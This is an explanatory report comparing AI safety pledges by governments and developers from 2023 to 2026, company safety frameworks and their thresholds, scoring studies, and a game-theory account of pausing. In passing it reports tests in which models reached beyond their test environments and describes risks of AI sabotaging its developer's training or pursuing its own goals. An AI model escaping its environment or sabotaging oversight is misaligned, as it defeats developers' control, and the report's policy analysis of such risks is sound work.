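# Consistency of AI safety commitments across countries and companies

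## The commitments and what consistent application means

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to assess, limit or disclose the risks from their models. Most concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable at the time. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the system. The promises are voluntary unless a law makes them binding. Governments began collecting them in 2023, usually around a summit or a meeting with chief executives. Legislatures have since turned parts of them into legal duties through the EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

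The pledges overlap but differ in wording, signatories and what they require of companies. A promise to let outsiders test a model, for instance, can lead two companies to act differently and can protect people in two countries differently.

### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Cohere and Nvidia, joined that September. The companies promised to test models with outside experts before release, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. Other commitments were to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, report publicly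 on what each model can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on large social problems, but the companies did not promise to stop at any particular level of danger.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, added that promise. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later, bringing the total to 20. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.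 The commitments repeat the eight White House promises in nearly the same order and then add to them.

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models, sets danger thresholds and responds when a model reaches them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company, or a law, requires a further safeguard, a report or a halt. The Seoul companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain how they chose them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it. The article also noted that a company may withhold information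 from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Chinese developers made a parallel set of promises at home. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published an AI Safety Commitment with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and computing infrastructure, be more open about their systems and research frontier safety.

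The next large pledge came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Joint Commitment). The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check those controls. They also promise to keep models from breaking into computer systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Trump described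 the document as "morally binding", and Duball reported that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it. Later announcements list SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI, as does *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Frontier developers who signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". The last qualification matters for a company such as Mistral AI, which has released model weights for anyone to download and cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Governments and companies also agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier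 models, to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and to share warnings of serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Three governments published slightly different versions of the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn and Sakana AI). The Dutch government's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), was published a day later. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The Canadian government noted that the statement was still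 open to new endorsements, which would explain the added countries but would hardly explain the missing company. The Dutch version and the French presidency's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the word does not appear in the Canadian version. This difference in the preamble doesn't change anyone's duties, but the omission is odd because outsiders have few other ways to check whether the promises are kept.

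The Dumfries House Principles are the newest and least specific of the pledges. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy talks, then ran confidential discussions through the autumn and published the principles on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, including that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that human accountability must hold where the stakes are highest, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. An outsider would struggle to tell when a company had broken one of these.

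It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles, so it is safer to say that the companies contributed to them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling the companies signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the principles carry no list of signatories. The organiser, the Ditchley Foundation, names the companies only as contributors in its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system.

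### Who signed what

The table covers thirteen large developers. "Not named" in the last column means the Ditchley Foundation did not list the company, though the foundation also mentioned "other major technology companies."

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Chinese alliance 2024 | Joint Commitment 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Contributed |
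| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Contributed |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Contributed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Contributed |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Contributed |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes | No | Contributed |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not named |
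| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not named |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not named |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | No | No | Not named |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No | No | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in every pledge outside China. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in Washington but did not join the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. No developer signed all six pledges, and DeepSeek and Alibaba share none with any American company. The Seoul commitments are the closest to a common text, signed by eleven of the thirteen developers. Zhipu is the only developer here that signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese alliance's document. For most pairs of companies, a comparison of how they keep "the same promise" therefore has to start from the Seoul commitments.

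### Four meanings of "consistent"

The complaint that companies apply a pledge inconsistently can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Companies can keep the same commitment and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, which they may define by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. One company might halt when a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and another when it estimates that release would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack above some figure. Definitions of "frontier AI" also vary. The Seoul text covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet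 Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, also includes leading models in specialised fields and the robots and software agents that developers build on them. A model that only designs proteins could therefore meet the report's definition but not the Seoul one.

Consistent application can mean that companies do what they committed to do. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to provide access, as Computer Weekly noted when the Seoul commitments came out. This kind of inconsistency is the easiest to understand, but it can mislead, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises.

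The Seoul text partly excuses companies from treating all countries alike. Signatories take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and share with such actors the details they keep from the public. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most of the large developers is the United States. The text gives no named role to other governments, such as those of Kenya or Indonesia, even if millions of their citizens use the model. Companies are still free to tell other governments more.

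Governments also differ in what they could do with such information. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so a company that sent the same warning to all 24 might get a competent response from only a few.

Consistency depends partly on whether a commitment stays the same over time. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. Some freedom to do this is unavoidable, since a test that was hard in 2024 may no longer distinguish between models two years later. But it also lets a company raise a threshold just as its newest model reaches it. To judge a change, outsiders need the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. Qiao and colleagues want countries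 to coordinate verification so that commitments and their implementation can be "checked, compared and tracked over time".

### When different treatment is justified

Consistent application can involve different treatment, because risks, products and laws differ from place to place. The Seoul signatories agreed that risk assessments should consider the context in which a company develops and deploys a model. For example, a company launching the same voice assistant in Norway and India might test whether it refuses dangerous requests in Norwegian for one market, and in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and several other languages for the other. The Indian launch would take more work and perhaps more time. This difference is legitimate because the extra testing gives Indian users the same protection as Norwegian ones.

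Now suppose the company blocks requests for help in making a pathogen wherever a regulator has asked it to, and leaves the block off elsewhere to save money. This defeats the purpose of the pledge, because someone planning an attack can use the unprotected version, and an outbreak that starts in a country without the block can spread to one that has it. The Paris signatories acknowledge that "frontier models transcend national borders" in their development, deployment and impact.

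The two cases differ in whether the company varies its conduct in response to a real difference in risk, product or law, and in whether the resulting harm stays where the safeguard is missing. Many real decisions will be harder to classify than these two. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good safety practice, since a company can neglect safety equally in every country.

### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and equivalence

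Governments have several ways to deal with differences between their rules. One is harmonisation, which means making rules, definitions or test methods the same, or nearly the same, across jurisdictions (territories with their own laws and enforcers). For example, two countries harmonise their driving tests when they adopt the same questions and pass mark.

Under mutual recognition, both countries keep their own driving tests and agree to let holders of each other's licences drive. One country can grant equivalence without the other doing the same. Its licensing office studies the foreign test and, if it finds that the test achieves the same result as its own, accepts foreign licence holders without a new exam. The office can withdraw its finding if the foreign test gets easier.

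For frontier AI, harmonisation might mean that British and Japanese evaluators run the same test of whether a model helps with bioweapons. Under mutual recognition, they would run different tests and accept each other's results. Under equivalence, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, might decide that complying with a Californian rule counts as complying with an EU one. The Paris Call already allows such arrangements, because its signatories commit to safety standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", and an authority can recognise a standard that another country wrote.

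## How one pledge becomes different company policies

The strictest promise in the Seoul commitments is to halt a model when no safeguard can keep its risk below the company's own threshold. In its press release, the UK government reserved this step for "the most extreme circumstances". The commitments, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also require each company to give examples of situations it would find intolerable and say what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

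The pledge leaves details open, and each company, rather than an outside body, settles them. The company chooses which risks to cover, writes its own threshold, picks the safeguard that goes with it, and appoints the people who judge whether the safeguard is good enough.

### The promise in four frameworks

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It covers four dangers. A model might significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It might replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon of this kind that could be as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. It might sabotage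 an organisation that relies on it, for example by tampering with how an AI company trains its next model. Or it might automate enough research to double the pace of AI progress.

For each danger, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For the simpler weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls and rewards for people who report flaws. It expects these to meet the standard it recommends for the industry too.

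Anthropic's plans for itself differ from its recommendations for the industry at the research threshold. It recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings. It does not promise to reach the industry standard, and says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

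Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve a decision to proceed if the argument for it depends heavily on risks that other developers already pose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate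 decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a detailed comparison of such documents by the research group SaferAI, found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of the risk areas it suggests: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research. Cohere explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered research on their likelihood immature.

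Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities that could produce them. One scenario is a fully automated break-in to a large company's network protected by up-to-date software and multi-factor login. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario, and to withhold release of one that would significantly help bring it about, until safeguards reduce the risk.

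| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
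| Threshold for help with weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats | Large increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Model uniquely enables a listed scenario |
| What the company must then do | Maintain existing protections or better | Have sufficient safeguards before release | Have an internal body approve a safety argument before general release | Stop development until the risk falls |
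| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate | Internal safety and compliance councils | Senior managers |
| Who can override | Board and trust must approve if rivals' risks are central to the case | Board | Not clear | Not clear |

In the third row, only Meta explicitly promises to halt, as companies did in the Seoul pledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind in effect promise to halt release if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic promises effort and minimum protections, and it can keep that promise while still releasing a model whose risk it considers high.

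### What the SaferAI scores show

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve Seoul signatories against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% if it gave limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

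Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best provision its peers have published for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study calls this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of risk management | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Median of twelve | Peer ceiling | Gap (points) |
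|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 41% | 38% | 27% | 20% | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 27% | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer models to copy. Even so, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The gap is narrowest in analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Even the best provisions in this area are weak, and weaker than the best in any other area, so copying them would help less.

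The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took aviation decades. The scores also measure what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. They don't measure the quality of a provision either. A company gets credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

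Small differences in rank mean little. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit promises. AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like research output, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, a broader report card, ranked Google DeepMind higher too. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

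Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025. The company replaced that version with 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and made four smaller revisions by July. The new version might score higher for transparency and lower for its promises to halt. The other eleven scores also apply only to the versions SaferAI read.

Revisions to a company's framework can matter more than its scores indicate. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found other promises that had become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

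### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation comes from wording that leaves companies discretion. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Google DeepMind's text includes the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" without specifying who decides. Suppose two companies get the same alarming test result, and both have policies saying they may consider a pause. One could pause for three months while the other briefly considers a pause and continues, and both would have kept their commitments.

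One argument for such flexibility is that nobody knows exactly which tests or safeguards will suit a model two years from now, and a rigid rule can force a company to waste effort on the wrong danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical, and on some criteria they give credit for outside audits, which can check what a company does even when its public promises are loose. They object to discretion that nobody outside the company can examine.

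Vague thresholds also cause company policies to differ. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a number or describing a situation that would show when a model has reached them.

Anthropic has the most experience of trying to be precise, and it found this harder than expected. Explaining its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it often could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

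The research threshold is hard to apply even though it includes a number. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain.

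The nonprofit evaluator METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

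On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than results observed from current models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the research. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic has not published enough of them. Another company with the same data could have waited for observed results and said nothing in November.

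Companies also put off choosing their safeguards. They tend to promise to "develop" protections, and for loss of control over AI they mostly describe research they hope to do. In its earlier policies, Anthropic left the higher of its numbered safety levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. In version 3.0 it gave up on specifying them. A promise to have adequate safeguards is hard to judge until someone specifies them, and by then the company may have a finished model that it wants to sell.

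Finally, companies measure a model's danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from its model with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta considers whether a catastrophe is already possible with existing tools. If a rival releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, an equally dangerous model from Meta may therefore add little new risk by Meta's measure, while OpenAI's baseline would not change. A moving baseline captures what one more release changes, but if every company uses one, each release makes the next look safer, and the total danger can grow without any company crossing its threshold.

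### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic once promised more than it does now. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment, whose safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly promised that the company would not train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

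Anthropic's reasons were that ambiguous thresholds had made it hard to persuade others to act, that the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth, and that some of the strongest safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argued that if only careful developers paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace".

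*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

The timing of the change invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. If it had, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6,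 which the old threshold did not yet require.

The old promise also had exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that a promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way of saying that Anthropic would delay only if others did.

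Williams and Freund describe the change as a change of starting point. Under the old policy Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Three clauses in the current policy set this out:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
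- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The clauses do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards, or safeguards nobody else can assess. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the clauses.

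Other companies' frameworks also take account of what other developers do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers had similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta does not need a separate clause because its risk measure already accounts for what other tools can do.

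Critics reply that a promise with such an exception hardly restrains anyone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that all AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted mostly negatively at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

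They ended up more favourable to Anthropic dropping the promise openly and publishing more about risks, which seemed better to them than keeping it. If Anthropic honoured the promise, it would fall behind, and if it used the exception, it would have a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite as honest, but the policy still doesn't fit the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds and may consider risks from other developers in doing so. On that reading, Anthropic keeps its pledge, but the pledge constrains signatories much less.

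### Why a company releases when both would rather pause

A simple example shows why companies write such exceptions. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model they cannot yet make safe, and each must either pause or release. The numbers stand for how good or bad the result is for each company, counting lost sales, lost position and its share of any harm.

| | B pauses | B releases |
|---|---|---|
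| **A pauses** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A releases** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B pauses, A gets −1 by pausing and +1 by releasing. If B releases, A gets −5 by pausing and −3 by releasing. Releasing is two points better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call releasing the dominant strategy. B has the same payoffs, so both release and get −3, although both would have preferred the −1 from pausing together. This situation is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

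Even if A is certain that B will pause, A still does better by releasing, so trust does not solve the problem. A's decision could change if it knew that B would pause only as long as A did. Suppose each company promises to pause for as long as the other does, and can see a release coming early enough to respond in kind. A can no longer get +1 by releasing alone, because B will release too. A must choose between −1 if both pause and −3 if both release, so it pauses.

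Now suppose B might miss the cheating. Let *p* be the chance that B notices in time and releases as well. If A cheats, it gets −3 with probability *p* and +1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 4*p*. Pausing gives it −1, so cheating is worse only if 1 − 4*p* < −1, or *p* > 1/2. With these numbers, a conditional pause holds only if each company is more likely than not to notice the other's cheating in time and respond by releasing.

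The checking has to work both ways. If A can inspect B's laboratory but B cannot inspect A's, B cannot make its pause depend on A's conduct. A can then release without fear of a response, and B expects this, so it has no reason to wait.

A penalty of more than two points for releasing could also change the result, by making pausing the better choice for each company whatever the other did. Someone would still have to detect the release and collect the penalty. Some laws now allow fines for companies that break their own frameworks, but these fines penalize a release only if the framework contains a firm promise to pause.

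The result depends on the example's numbers, which a company might reasonably dispute. Suppose that releasing alone gives the company −2 instead of +1, because an unsafe model would also harm its own customers and reputation. Each company would then do better to pause if the other paused, and would choose to pause if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do so. Trust would therefore help. Someone who thinks an unsafe release would be a disaster for everyone, including the company behind it, should expect cooperation to be easier than in the first table.

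Companies know far less about one another than a conditional pause requires. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor clauses apply. The second clause requires strong evidence about *all* competitors with a sufficiently capable model, but Stelling and colleagues noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework. METR's review shows that outsiders can examine a company's private evidence in some depth. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and a company learns nothing about its competitors from a review of its own evidence.

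Companies do sometimes pause alone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that a company loses much less from a short pause than the −5 in the example, but it is little evidence about a pause long enough for a competitor to take the lead.

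In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants laws that would slow all developers together. One of his proposals, Nolan reports, would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this alone, with a 14-day wait.

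## How far companies have kept their pledges

Outsiders know more about what AI companies have promised than about whether they have kept those promises, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anyone can see whether a company published a safety framework by the agreed date, but it is much harder to see how well the company protects its model weights.

### The White House commitments

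*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

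Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Many of the disagreements came from vaguely worded commitments, such as promises to protect children that didn't say how.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%). The average was 53.3% according to the text of Wang and colleagues' published paper, 54% according to its abstract, and 52% according to the abstract on the journal's website.

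Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its main text. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, those averages correspond to 8 and 11 points out of 48. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed scores but none in the lower average.

A low score here is only weak evidence of poor security, because even a careful company has a reason not to describe its defences in detail: doing so may help thieves get past them. However, Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

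Eight companies' scores of zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws are harder to excuse, because incentives such as rewards only work if people know about them. There was evidence of sharing non-public information with the government only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Some high scores are misleading too. The best average, 92%, was for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, but companies that made no audio or image models got these points automatically. The average for the eight companies that did make them was 84%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

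Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices, and these six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Being a large frontier developer therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early.

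The study's main limitation is that a company could keep seven of the eight commitments in full and still score zero on them. This is because companies promised to give the public information only under the other one, on public reporting.

### Missing frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, showed soon after the deadline that six of the 20 signatories had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six companies as having published nothing.

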